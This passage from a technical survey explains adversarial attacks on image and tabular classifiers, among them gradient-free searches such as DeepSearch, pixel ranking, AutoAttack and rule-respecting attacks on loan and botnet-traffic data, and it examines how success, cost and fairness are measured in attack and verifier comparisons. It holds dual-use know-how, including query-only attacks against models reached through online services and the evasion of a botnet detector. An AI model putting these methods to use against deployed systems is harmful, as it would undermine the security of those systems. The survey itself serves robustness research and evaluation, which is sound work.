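FGSM and PGD usually change every pixel slightly. An n-pixel attack may make large changes, but only to a few pixels, so it needs a way to rank the pixels.

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) rank pixels by how much raising them helps turn an image into a chosen wrong class, the target. For each pixel, let a be the slope of the target's score and b the sum of the slopes of the other scores. If a is negative or b is positive, raising the pixel would lower the target's score or raise the total of the others, so its rank is zero. Otherwise its rank is a × |b|. The attack raises the top-ranked pixels, recalculates the slopes and repeats until the network outputs the target class or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels.

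Few single pixels pass both conditions, so the attack ranks pairs. In the paper's example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each fails one condition, but their sums, a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, pass both and give the pair a rank of about 26.6. A 784-pixel image has 306,936 pairs, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size.

This attack made an early digit-recognition network output the chosen wrong digit 97.1% of the time. It changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784, and took less than a second per image. DeepCheck, which a later section covers, also ranks pixels before it changes them.

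A ranking can miss inputs that work only in combination. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, which both start at 0.5 and can move between 0 and 1, and its margin is 1 − 4·ReLU(x + y − 1.5). Both slopes are zero at the starting point, so both inputs rank last, and adding the slopes in pairs still gives zero. Raising either input alone to 1 leaves the margin at 1, but raising both to 1 lowers it to −1.

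### Searching with queries alone

Some attacks use only the scores that the network returns. These black-box attacks need no access to the weights, so they also work against a network that an attacker can reach only through an online service. Each query takes time and often costs money, but it requires only one forward pass.

The crudest heuristic search samples the region at random. In the one-input network, the two adversarial stretches (above 0.85 and below about 0.033) fill 0.183 of the region, so a uniform sample has a 18.3% chance of being adversarial, and ten samples have about an 87% chance of including at least one adversarial input. Random sampling can be impractical for images. Even if the adversarial inputs filled half the range of each of 784 pixels, a uniform sample would be adversarial with probability 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶.

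Black-box searches therefore need something to guide them. Software testers have long used fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs, and they often favour inputs that make new parts of the code run. The equivalent for networks is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests have activated. It seems to be a poor guide. In *Efficient Adversarial Input Generation via Neural Net Patching*, Khan, Madhukar and Sharma (2022) cite evidence that testers who aim for coverage find fewer faults. The network's output scores guide the search better.

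The falsifier in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* uses the scores to shrink the region. It draws random samples, keeps the few with the best scores and picks one of those. It then chooses one input variable at random and narrows its range, cutting off the worse samples on either side. It repeats this in the smaller region until it finds a counterexample or the region has almost no width.

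This can go wrong early. Suppose the margin is 1 until x passes 0.749 and falls after that, and the first samples are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. All three have the same margin, so the program picks the best one arbitrarily. If it keeps 0.2, it may lower the upper limit to 0.3, and then no later sample can reach the range where the margin falls. If one sample had been 0.8, the program would have kept it and raised the lower limit instead.

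### DeepSearch

Zhang, Chowdhury and Christakis (2019), in *DeepSearch*, built a black-box attack on the observation that a linear function over a box is always lowest at a corner. To find the right corner, it is enough to test each pixel separately at its upper and lower limits and keep the value that gives the lower result. DeepSearch treats the network as if it were linear, jumps to the corner that this suggests, and repeats the test from there if the network is still right:

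```
repeat until the network is wrong or the queries run out:
    find the wrong class with the score closest to the correct one
    for each pixel:
        try its upper and lower limits, leaving the others alone
        note which limit brings the two scores closer together
    set all pixels to the noted limits at once
```

The first round takes two queries for each of the n pixel values. After that, the image is already at a corner, so one of the two results is known and each round takes n queries. Finding an adversarial input in k rounds takes at most 2n + n(k − 1) queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so the first round alone takes 6,144 queries.

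DeepSearch reduces queries by changing neighbouring pixels together. On CIFAR-10, it begins with 4 × 4 blocks, which gives 192 groups, and splits them into smaller blocks only if the attack fails. It starts with every pixel at its lower limit, so the first round takes one query per group. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, grouping pixels cut the average number of queries from 462 to 247. The median with grouping was 196, just over the 192 needed for one round. Once DeepSearch finds an adversarial image, it can look for one closer to the original by shrinking the box around the original and searching again.

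Zhang and colleagues compared it with four other black-box attacks on 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset. Each attack could change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. It could use up to 20,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table gives each attack's success rate and its average number of queries when it succeeded.

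| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, trained on adversarial images | ImageNet, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| QL-NES | 52.8%, 1,360 | 30.1%, 4,408 | 90.3%, 2,300 |
| Bandits | 92.6%, 838 | 39.2%, 2,952 | 92.1%, 930 |
| SimBA | 71.6%, 1,311 | 41.2%, 2,425 | 61%, 4,379 |
| Parsimonious | 100%, 339 | 47.4%, 1,228 | 98.3%, 660 |
| DeepSearch | 100%, 247 | 47.7%, 963 | 99.3%, 561 |

These results are from 2019, but they show how much the choice of search matters when the network and the region stay the same. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, QL-NES would have made the network look robust on nearly half of the images, though every one of those images had an adversarial input. The runner-up, Parsimonious, also searches only the corners of the box.

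The result on the defended network, which came from Mądry and colleagues, is more surprising. DeepSearch reached a 47.7% success rate without computing any gradients. AutoAttack later reduced the accuracy of what is probably the same network from 87% to 44%, which means it succeeded on about 49% of the images the network had classified correctly.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. In each generation it combines pairs of them, makes random changes to the offspring and keeps the best. The one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 described earlier works this way. Evolutionary search usually needs many queries, but it doesn't need the margin to slope in a useful direction, and its candidates can spread over several parts of the region at once.

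### A target one-thousandth wide

A small change to the one-input network separates the methods more sharply. Let the margin be

m = 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.749)

with x still between 0 and 1. It is negative only when x is above 0.999, so a random sample succeeds once in 1,000 tries. Even 1,000 samples all fail about 37% of the time.

A gradient run is much more likely to succeed than a random sample, because it only has to start on the slope. Any start above 0.749 leads to x = 1, where the margin is −0.004, so about one run in four succeeds. A 95% chance of success takes eleven runs of several steps each, compared with about 3,000 random samples. A run from the original input, x = 0.5, doesn't move because the gradient there is zero.

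The width of the target makes little difference to the exact solver, because one neuron gives it at most two cases to check. If the neuron is inactive, the margin is 1, and if it is active, the conditions are linear and solving them gives x above 0.999. If the number in the formula were 0.76 instead of 0.749, the lowest margin would be 0.04, and the solver would prove that no adversarial input exists. Every heuristic would fail on that problem, and its failures would look the same as an unlucky run on the original one.

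DeepSearch would succeed with 0.749 because it tries x = 1 straight away. But it tries only the endpoints of the range, so it would never find adversarial inputs between, say, 0.7 and 0.701.

Gradients can also lead a search away from adversarial inputs. If the 6 in the margin of the earlier two-neuron network is changed to a 4, the margin at x = 0 becomes 0.2, so the only adversarial inputs are those above 0.85. A run that starts below 0.2 still moves to zero and stops there, at a local optimum where the network's answer is still correct. The chance of success per run drops from 0.6 to 0.4, and taking more steps doesn't raise it.

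### Flat losses and poor settings

The gradient of an attack's loss can be zero even where the network's scores change with the input. Most attacks use the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability the network gives the correct class. With two classes and a margin of 110, the wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, and the gradient of the loss is then exactly zero too.

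Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradient and made PGD far more effective, without changing any of the network's decisions. They therefore proposed a loss that divides the negated margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that scaling the scores doesn't change it.

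The choice of loss can decide whether an attack succeeds. On another CIFAR-10 network, which had 93.5% accuracy on unaltered images, the improved PGD reduced accuracy to 89.5% with cross-entropy and to 0% with the new loss. The cross-entropy attack alone would have made the network look almost perfectly robust. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the attack with the new loss made nine runs per image, each aimed at a different wrong class.

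Step size is another common problem. If the steps are too large, the search jumps over good inputs, and if they are too small, it settles early near its starting point. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) chooses the step size at random, which gave better results than ordinary PGD without extra computation. Croce and Hein's version starts with steps as wide as the whole region and checks its progress at intervals. If the loss has risen in fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. The user sets only the number of steps.

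Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks that other researchers had published as defences. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The differences are approximate because some of the original figures came from part of the test set, but gaps this large mean the earlier searches had missed adversarial inputs for a large share of the images.

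No single attack in the package was reliable by itself. PGD with cross-entropy, on its worst network, left accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did. The largest gap was 70 points for the random search, 59 for FAB, and just under 12 for PGD with the new loss. The attacks failed on different networks, which is the main argument for running several. On one network, the best gradient attack left 32% accuracy, while the random search, which is unaffected by misleading gradients, left 20%.

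### Inputs that must obey rules

Any small change to an image gives another image, but many other kinds of input have rules that a small change can break. In a loan record, for example, the monthly instalment has to match the amount, the interest rate and the number of months, so an attack that changes only one of these numbers produces a loan that cannot exist.

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) compared four attacks on such data. One network judged loan applications, whose features had to satisfy 10 rules relating them to each other. Another detected botnet traffic (traffic from hijacked computers), whose features had to satisfy 360. Both datasets also had features that the attacker could not change.

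Ordinary PGD does not account for the rules. A variant passes PGD's output to Gurobi, the commercial solver from the previous section, which searches for a nearby record that obeys them. A third attack, C-PGD, subtracts a penalty from the loss for each broken rule. The last, MoEvA2, is an evolutionary search. It starts with copies of the original record, which already obeys the rules, and selects candidates by the network's score, the distance from the original and the total penalty for broken rules.

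| Attack | Loans: obeys the rules | Loans: fools the network | Loans: both | Botnet: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, then solver repair | 2.43% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% | 0% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% | 100% |

Gurobi could repair every botnet record, but the network classified all the repaired records correctly. This is weak evidence about exact solving, because Gurobi was given only the rules, not the network, so its repairs could undo the very changes that had made a record adversarial. A fair test of an exact solver would encode both the rules and the network in one formula.

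A solver can also work through the network in stages. For images, Khan and colleagues use Gurobi to find a small change to the weights of a middle layer that would produce a wrong answer. They then discard the layers after it and repeat the search on what remains, until they have a change to the first layer's weights. Finally, they solve for a change to the input that has the same effect. In their toy example, this turns the input (0.5, 0.5) into the adversarial input (1/12, 1/24). The formulas stay small because each stage keeps only one of the possible solutions to the stage before, but this also means that an adversarial input may still exist when a stage has no solution.

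The 2021 comparison also made gradient attacks look weaker than they are. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, suspected that C-PGD's settings caused its weak results. Their new version, CAPGD, adapts its step size as Croce and Hein's attack does, recalculates dependent values such as the instalment after every step, and starts from a random point as well as from the original record. They also built CAA, which runs CAPGD first and uses the evolutionary search only on records where CAPGD fails. The table gives some of the results, with accuracy under attack followed by running time in seconds.

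| Data and network | Accuracy before attack | CAPGD | Evolutionary search | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, RLN | 68.3% | 0.2%, 1 s | 0.8%, 50 s | 0.0%, 10 s |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1%, 5 s | 10.7%, 124 s | 7.9%, 83 s |
| Hospital patients, TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2%, 5 s | 13.9%, 77 s | 5.3%, 25 s |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1%, 7 s | 0.0%, 157 s | 0.0%, 182 s |
| Botnet, RLN | 97.8% | 97.8%, 9 s | 94.0%, 98 s | 94.0%, 112 s |

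C-PGD had not lowered accuracy at all on the loan network in the first row, but with better settings the attack succeeded on nearly every record in a second. On the botnet data, however, CAPGD still failed completely against all five networks. The 2021 paper's explanation for C-PGD, that hundreds of penalties pull the gradient in conflicting directions, probably applies here too. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same combination of attacks on newer models, running the fast one first and then the slow one.

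The last row of the table shows that a network can look robust because the search stopped too soon. RLN kept 94% accuracy on botnet data after 100 rounds of evolutionary search, but its accuracy fell below 40% after 200 rounds and to zero after 1,000. Two other botnet networks, TabTransformer and STG, still resisted the attack after 1,000 rounds. They may be robust, or a longer or different search may be needed to find their adversarial inputs, and more failed runs could not establish which is true.

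## How success, cost and scale are measured

Whether a heuristic beats an exact solver can depend on how the experimenter counts. In a hypothetical experiment, a network classifies 100 images correctly. Of these, 40 are attackable, meaning that the perturbation region around the image contains an adversarial input, and the other 60 are robust. The solver has up to 600 seconds per image, and the heuristic has up to 10.

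| | Solver | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| 40 attackable images | 30 attacks found, 10 timeouts | 38 attacks found, 2 missed |
| 60 robust images | 45 proofs, 15 timeouts | no answer on any |
| Average time when it answers | 20 s | 0.4 s |
| Time when it doesn't | 600 s | 10 s |

### Success out of what

The success rate is the number of attacks found divided by the number of inputs. Only 40 of the 100 images have an adversarial input, so no method could score above 40% over all the images. The solver's rate is 30% and the heuristic's is 38%. Over the 40 attackable images, the rates are 75% and 95%. These are a better measure of the search, because a rate over all images also depends on how robust the network is.

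The heuristic finds more adversarial inputs than the solver, 38 against 30. But the solver decides more queries, 75 against 38, because it also proves that 45 have no adversarial input. The number of queries decided matters to a certifier but not to an attacker.

In real experiments, researchers seldom know which inputs are attackable. They can treat the inputs on which at least one tool succeeded as the full set, but this can overstate the best tool's success rate. If the heuristic also succeeded on all 30 images that the solver did, only 38 images would count as attackable, and the heuristic's rate would be 100% even though it misses two attackable images.

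The denominator may also include images that the network misclassifies before anyone changes them. The formula in *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations, counts such images as successes at distance zero. Suppose the 100 images came from a test set of 125, and the network misclassified the other 25. The heuristic would then have 63 successes out of 125, or 50%, and the solver 55, or 44%, although neither tool did any searching for the extra 25. To avoid inflating the rate, *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which introduced the SimBA attack, used only images that the network classified correctly.

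A success rate means little without the distance and number of queries the attack was allowed. *Back in Black* (2021) gives the example of two black-box attacks on the same ImageNet network, with reported rates of 92.2% and 100%, and these rates alone don't show that the second attack is stronger. With no limit on distance, every attack should succeed, since it could replace the image with one from another class, so the unlimited rate is a useful check on the attack. In one of the CIFAR-10 tests by Cinà and colleagues, a library's version of an attack called BB reached only 38% without any limit on distance, which points to a problem with the attack rather than a robust network.

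### Time, and what to do with timeouts

The invented experiment gives very different average times, depending on how the unanswered queries count.

| Treatment of unanswered queries | Solver | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 20 s | 0.4 s |
| Count the time actually spent | 165 s | 6.35 s |
| Count twice the 600-second limit | 315 s | 744 s |

In the middle row, the solver's average is (75 × 20 + 25 × 600) ÷ 100, and the heuristic's is (38 × 0.4 + 62 × 10) ÷ 100. The bottom row uses PAR-2 (penalised average runtime with a factor of 2), a common score for solvers. *AutoSAT* (2024) gives an example with three queries and a limit of 100 seconds. The solver answers the first in 80 seconds, would need 120 for the second, and returns nothing for the third. The first counts as 80 seconds and the other two as 200 each, twice the limit, so the score is the average, 160.

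The solver scores better on PAR-2 in the invented experiment because the measure penalises the heuristic for all 60 robust images, which it could not have answered. On the 40 attackable images alone, the solver scores 315 seconds and the heuristic about 60. The score also depends on the time limit. If the penalty were twice the heuristic's own limit of 10 seconds, instead of twice the solver's 600, the heuristic would score 12.55 seconds over all 100 images.

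The factor of two is a convention, and a different factor could change the ranking. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026), which concerns a different kind of problem, counts unsolved cases at one, two and ten times a 300-second limit. The order of its three methods stays the same, but the weakest method's average is 3.6 times the best method's with a factor of one and 5.3 times with a factor of ten.

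Leaving timeouts out of an average removes the hardest queries. If each tool's average leaves out only its own timeouts, the averages cover different queries. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) avoids this when it compares the search depth of two ways of splitting a problem into cases. For one property, it uses only the networks that both methods finished within three hours. This compares the methods on the same networks, but it excludes at least two that the new method finished and the old one didn't.

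A similar choice produces an odd average in König's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*. König counts timeouts at the limit of 3,600 seconds, but averages only over queries that at least one tool solved. The solver Marabou solved five of 400 MNIST queries on networks with max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several values. No other tool in that group could handle these networks, so Marabou's average of 57 seconds covers only those five queries. Counting the other 395 at the limit would raise it to about 3,556 seconds.

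A verifier can also leave a query unanswered without timing out. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, almost a third of the inconclusive results came in the first few seconds of a 900-second limit, because many verifiers rejected the query. Nearly all the wrong answers came that early too. An average of the time actually spent therefore makes a tool look fast if it quickly rejects hard queries or gets them wrong. PAR-2 corrects for the rejected queries, but wrong answers can be caught only by checking them.

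Someone who needs only one adversarial input cares about the time to the first attack. Suppose each tool in the invented experiment works through the 100 images in random order and stops at its first success. On average, the heuristic would need about 16 seconds and the solver about 530, assuming the solver's attacks and proofs take equally long. Timeouts would account for nearly all of the solver's time.

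### Queries, passes and solver calls

Running time depends on the computer, so researchers often count operations instead. For black-box attacks, they usually count queries. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark for such attacks, averages queries over successful attacks only, as Zhang and colleagues did for DeepSearch. This average can make an attack that succeeds only on easy images look efficient. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) warns that it gives "a false sense" for attacks with low success rates, and adds a second average over all images.

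*Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also reports results with every failure counted at the limit of 10,000 queries. On the defended CIFAR-10 network, DeepSearch needed 22% fewer queries per success than the runner-up, Parsimonious. If each failure is instead counted at that test's limit of 20,000, their averages become about 10,900 and 11,100, a difference of less than 2%. DeepSearch's median rises from 196 to 20,000 because it failed on more than half of the images.

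Gradient attacks differ in how many passes they use per step, so Cinà and colleagues limited each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image in total. However, an attack that uses fewer passes can take longer to run. In one CIFAR-10 test, the DDN and APGD attacks found equally good adversarial images. APGD used 1,530 passes and took 709 seconds, while DDN used 1,996 passes and took 278 seconds.

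For an exact solver, the comparable units are solver calls and the number of cases visited within each call. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports running time and visited cases for its additions to the solver Marabou, along with the time the additions themselves take. All three figures are needed because a solver that visits fewer cases can still be slower if it spends longer on each. The number of calls is a poor measure of computation, since a call can last milliseconds or, as with Reluplex, two days. Solver calls also can't be converted into network queries at a fixed rate, so the computation used by a solver and a heuristic can be compared only in time or money.

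### How good the attack is

Successful attacks can differ in how much they change the image. Researchers call this distortion, and usually measure it as the largest change to any pixel, the Euclidean distance from the original, or the number of changed pixels. These measures can rank attacks differently. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.05 gives a largest change of 0.05 and a Euclidean distance of 1.4, while changing a single pixel by 0.9 gives 0.9 on both. The first attack has the smaller distortion by largest change, and the second by the other two measures.

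In the DeepSearch experiments on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, which attack had the lower average distortion depended on the distance measure. Zhang and colleagues express distortion as a percentage of the size of the original image. Measured by the largest change to any pixel value, DeepSearch averaged 1.64% and SimBA 3.36%. Measured by Euclidean distance, DeepSearch averaged 3.08% and SimBA 2.19%. DeepSearch was designed to keep the largest change small, while SimBA was designed for Euclidean distance.

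Average distortion has the same weakness as average queries. QL-NES averaged 1.24% on that network, lower than DeepSearch, but it succeeded on only about half of the images. On just those images, Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSearch averaged 1.2%. However, the comparison also favors DeepSearch, because its query counts leave out its search for a closer image after the first success. Its low distortion therefore took more queries than reported.

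An attack's distortion is only an upper limit on the smallest change that would work. Cinà and colleagues score each attack by how near it comes to the best result that any of their attacks achieved. Suppose there are two images, and the smallest successful changes found by any attack are 0.02 and 0.04. An attack that needs 0.03 and 0.04 scores

(0.04 − 0.035) ÷ (0.04 − 0.03) = 50%

where 0.04 is the distance at which the best attacks have broken both images, 0.035 is this attack's average distance and 0.03 is the best average. An attack that matches the best on every image scores 100%. That would still not make its changes the smallest possible, because every attack in the comparison may have missed a smaller one. An exact solver can settle that for small networks, as Tjeng and colleagues did for MNIST.

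### What counts as a large problem

Networks with the same number of neurons can have very different numbers of parameters (weights and biases). An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,300 parameters. An MNIST network with one hidden layer of 300 ReLUs has about 238,500 parameters, because each ReLU has 784 input weights. An exact solver must handle 300 either-or conditions for either network, but a gradient step takes about 18 times as much computation on the MNIST network.

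The number of inputs can be even more misleading, because only the inputs that may change make the search harder. If one pixel of a 784-pixel image may change, and pixels have 256 grey levels, there are 784 × 255 = 199,920 changed images. A computer can run all of them through the network, and if none fools it, this proves that no one-pixel change to that image can, however many neurons the network has. An exact method that scales to a huge network may therefore have solved a small problem. A claim about scale should include both the size of the network and the share of inputs that could vary.

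*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that track difficulty more closely. One estimates the share of unstable ReLUs. Another estimates how many inputs the margin effectively depends on. It adds up the absolute values of the margin's slopes, squares the total and divides by the sum of the squared slopes. Slopes of 3, 0, 0 and 0 give 9 ÷ 9 = 1, and slopes of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 16 ÷ 4 = 4. In the paper's tests, the share of unstable ReLUs had little effect on timeouts when this second measure was small.

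### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison tests every tool on the same networks, inputs and perturbation region, which is simple to arrange. It also gives the tools comparable hardware, time, tuning and numbers of random seeds, which involves choices that can decide the result.

Many verifiers run on an ordinary processor, where each core can handle a separate query. Others, like most gradient attacks, run on a graphics card and use all of it for one query. König tried to compare the two kinds of verifier fairly by price. Renting a suitable machine with a graphics card cost 46.9 times as much per hour as renting one without, so König cut the time limit for the graphics-card tools by that factor, from an hour to about 77 seconds. They were still the most cost-efficient in many of the tests, although König describes the calculation as only illustrative. Suppose the same price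 ratio applied to the invented experiment, and the heuristic needed a graphics card but the solver didn't. The heuristic's 0.4 seconds per success would then cost as much as 19 seconds of the solver's time, close to the 20 seconds the solver takes per success. Its 6.35 seconds per query would cost as much as 298 seconds of the solver's time, more than the 165 seconds the solver takes per query.

Memory can be a limit too. In König's tests, the verifier nnenum left 746 of 2,500 MNIST queries unsolved, mostly because it reached its 3 GB memory limit. With 30 GB, it solved few more and ran out of time instead. Comparing only running times can also miss an improvement. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) lists a series of queries on which the old and new versions of Marabou both stopped after an hour without an answer, but on the first, the new version used about a seventeenth of the memory.

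The invented solver's time limit per image was 60 times the heuristic's, and no single limit is right for both. A longer limit might let the heuristic find its last two attacks, and a shorter one would leave the solver with fewer answers. Plotting queries solved against time or query count shows the result for every limit. The full curve matters because two methods' curves can cross. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, a variant called SimBA-DCT succeeded faster at first than plain SimBA but ended with a lower success rate.

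There is more than one fair way to handle tuning. König ran each verifier with its default settings, as a newcomer would. Zhang and colleagues tried several settings for each attack and kept the best. The risk is mixing the two approaches by comparing a carefully tuned new method with old ones on their default settings.

The choice of software library can matter more than the choice of attack. In one CIFAR-10 test, Cinà and colleagues measured 90.9% on the scale described above for the original version of APGD and 26% for the version in the ART library. The ART version started from five random points instead of one. These restarts used up the 2,000 passes before the attack could search for smaller changes, although restarts usually help an attack.

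Many heuristics start from random points, so their results vary with the random seed. If the invented heuristic has a 95% chance of success on each attackable image, its total will typically vary by one or two around 38 from run to run, so a rival's total of 39 may be due to chance. An experimenter who runs five seeds and keeps the best result should also count the computation used by all five. Repeats take a long time with slow tools, and Troxell and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required limited theirs.

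### Common practice

Published comparisons often fall short of these conditions. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed how researchers test verifiers. Most papers used few benchmarks, often created just to test the paper's own method, and it was often unclear how the older tools used for comparison had been chosen. As a result, researchers claimed that several methods were the state of the art although nobody had compared them directly. There was also no agreed test protocol, a complaint repeated in König's 2025 thesis. König and colleagues credit the annual competition with covering a wider range of networks and tools, but object that its overall ranking suggests a single best tool.

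Their own study ran eight verifiers on 79 networks, with 100 images for each, and used about 16 years of processor time and one year of graphics-card time. It counted both the queries each tool solved and those that only that tool solved, and the two counts ranked the tools differently. Among the three graphics-card tools, α,β-CROWN solved the most queries on MNIST ReLU networks, 2,247 of 2,500, but none that the other two had both missed. MN-BaB solved 2,103, including 18 that neither of the others solved. The comparison was uneven in one respect, because the study ran the processor-based tools through a shared interface whose version of VeriNet was out of date.

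Comparisons of attacks have similar problems. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists inconsistent networks and measures, library versions not checked against the original code, and unequal amounts of computation. Troxell and colleagues add that verification benchmarks generally don't include the correct answers. Without them, nobody can calculate the success rate on attackable inputs, which in the invented experiment was 75% for the solver and 95% for the heuristic. Most published success rates therefore combine the quality of the search with the robustness of the network.

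## Replacing the solver in one attack: DeepCheck and its successor

Of all the published attacks, DeepCheck comes closest to a controlled experiment comparing solvers with heuristics. The original version used an SMT solver, and a few years later another group replaced the solver with a heuristic and kept most of the rest.

### A network as a program

DeepCheck comes from software testing. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) translates a trained network into an ordinary program with one small block of code per neuron. Each block calculates the neuron's sum, then applies the ReLU with an "if" statement. When the program runs on an image, it takes one branch of every "if". The list of branches taken is the image's activation pattern.

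Symbolic execution means running a program with variables in place of some of its inputs, and recording what must be true of the variables for the program to take a particular path. DeepCheck leaves all but one or two pixels at their original values. Along the original image's path, each neuron's sum is then a linear formula in the remaining variables. With one variable pixel x, it has the form B + Cx, where B and C are constants. DeepCheck gives Z3 three kinds of condition:

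- every neuron keeps its state, so B + Cx is above zero if the neuron was active and at most zero if it wasn't
- a chosen wrong class scores higher than every other class
- x stays within the legal range of pixel values

For example, suppose that one pixel can vary between 0 and 1, that it starts at 0.3, and that the margin depends on it as follows:

m = 0.8 − ReLU(x − 0.1) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

At x = 0.3, the first neuron is active and the second is not, and on this path the margin is 0.9 − x. The conditions are x > 0.1, x ≤ 0.5 and 0.9 − x < 0. The last condition requires x > 0.9, which contradicts x ≤ 0.5, so Z3 returns UNSAT. But every x above 0.7 is adversarial, and at x = 1 the real margin is −0.6. DeepCheck misses these inputs because they activate the second neuron.

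DeepCheck also uses the constants C to decide which pixels to try first. Gopinath and colleagues point out that a pixel's coefficient in the formula for a class score is the slope of that score, the same number a gradient attack computes. DeepCheck can rank pixels by this coefficient, by its absolute value, or by the coefficient times the pixel's current value. The original DeepCheck therefore already used a gradient heuristic before running its exact solver.

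### Ten digits

*Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) contains the fullest test of DeepCheck. The network had 784 inputs and four layers of ten neurons each, and it classified 92% of MNIST images correctly. That was well below the best networks of the time, but Gopinath and colleagues chose it because it was simple enough to be practical to analyse. They attacked ten training images, one of each digit.

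DeepCheck tried each of the 784 pixels in every image. Across all the images, it found 126 pixels that could each change the network's answer alone, without changing the activation pattern. Every image had at least one such pixel. The image of the 7 had 47 and the 5 had 36, while the 2, the 3 and the 6 had one each.

The order in which DeepCheck tried the pixels made a large difference to the number it went through before its first success.

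| Image | Row by row | Ranked by absolute coefficient | Ranked by coefficient | Ranked by coefficient × pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 489 | 60 | 23 | 6 |
| 2 | 516 | 119 | 66 | 19 |
| 3 | 346 | 254 | 169 | 21 |
| 7 | 156 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of all ten | 286 | 77 | 45 | 8 |

Each pixel tried requires at least one solver call, so the best ranking cut the calls needed for a first success by a factor of about 34, with the same solver and conditions. Most of the saving that a heuristic can bring to this attack may therefore come from choosing which pixels to try, without changing the solver.

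A ranking is less dependable as a filter. Across the ten images, the 78 top-ranked pixels in each, a tenth of the total, included only 72 of the 126 pixels that worked. Gopinath and colleagues write in their discussion that the top 10% is enough to generate all possible one-pixel attacks, but their counts support this for only five of the ten images.

For two-pixel attacks, DeepCheck needs the filter because an image has 306,936 pairs of pixels. It used only the 39 top-ranked pixels, or 741 pairs per image. Across the ten images, 2,830 of these 7,410 pairs changed the network's answer, and in 819 of those neither pixel worked alone. For seven images, the two top-ranked pixels were enough.

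The same paper applies DeepCheck to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For this, Gopinath and colleagues used a Python version that calls a linear-programming solver instead of Z3, because it scales better. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the solver usually returned a list that matched no real word. The program therefore substituted the nearest real words and ran the new sentence through the network. Sometimes the classification had not changed, so the solver's answer, though exact for the formula, did not guarantee that the new sentence would work.

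### What "no solution" proves

If the solver finds no solution, this proves the network robust only to changes in the particular pixels in the formula, and only as long as every neuron keeps its original state. Gopinath and colleagues claim a much broader guarantee, that the network is robust to changes in the chosen number of inputs. In the example above, the solver correctly returns UNSAT although nearly a third of the pixel's range is adversarial.

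The choice of pixels further limits the two-pixel results. DeepCheck checked 741 pairs, which is 0.24% of the pairs in an image. Even if all of them had returned UNSAT, that would not have ruled out attacks on the other pairs, even within the original activation pattern.

A complete proof for one-pixel attacks would have to follow every pixel across its whole range, through each activation pattern that occurs on the way. This is not hard on a network this small, and trying all 199,920 one-pixel changes would also settle the question. DeepCheck therefore saved little work by fixing the pattern, and it lost the guarantee.

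Speed was only one reason for the restriction. Testing tools of the time, including DeepXplore and DeepTest, generated inputs that activated new neurons, so they did not look for errors among inputs that the network processes in the same way as a correctly classified image. Gopinath and colleagues were surprised to find such errors, and they suggest retraining the network on more inputs that follow the same path. An adversarial input with a different pattern is no use for that. But an attacker has no reason to care about the pattern, and the successor was designed with attackers in mind.

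### HA4FNN

DeepCheck's successor is HA4FNN, short for "heuristic-based attack for feed-forward neural networks". In *Các phương pháp đảm bảo tính chắc chắn cho một số mô hình học sâu*, a doctoral thesis on ensuring the robustness of deep neural networks, Nguyễn (2023) attributes DeepCheck's low success rate to the fixed activation pattern and the SMT solver, neither of which HA4FNN uses.

HA4FNN starts much as DeepCheck does. It translates the network into C code and adds a marker statement to each branch, because a compiled program doesn't normally record which branches it took. It then compiles the code, runs it on the original image and uses symbolic execution to turn the path into constraints. Unlike DeepCheck, it then drops the constraints that keep each neuron in the same state and uses a heuristic solver to search for pixel values that satisfy the rest.

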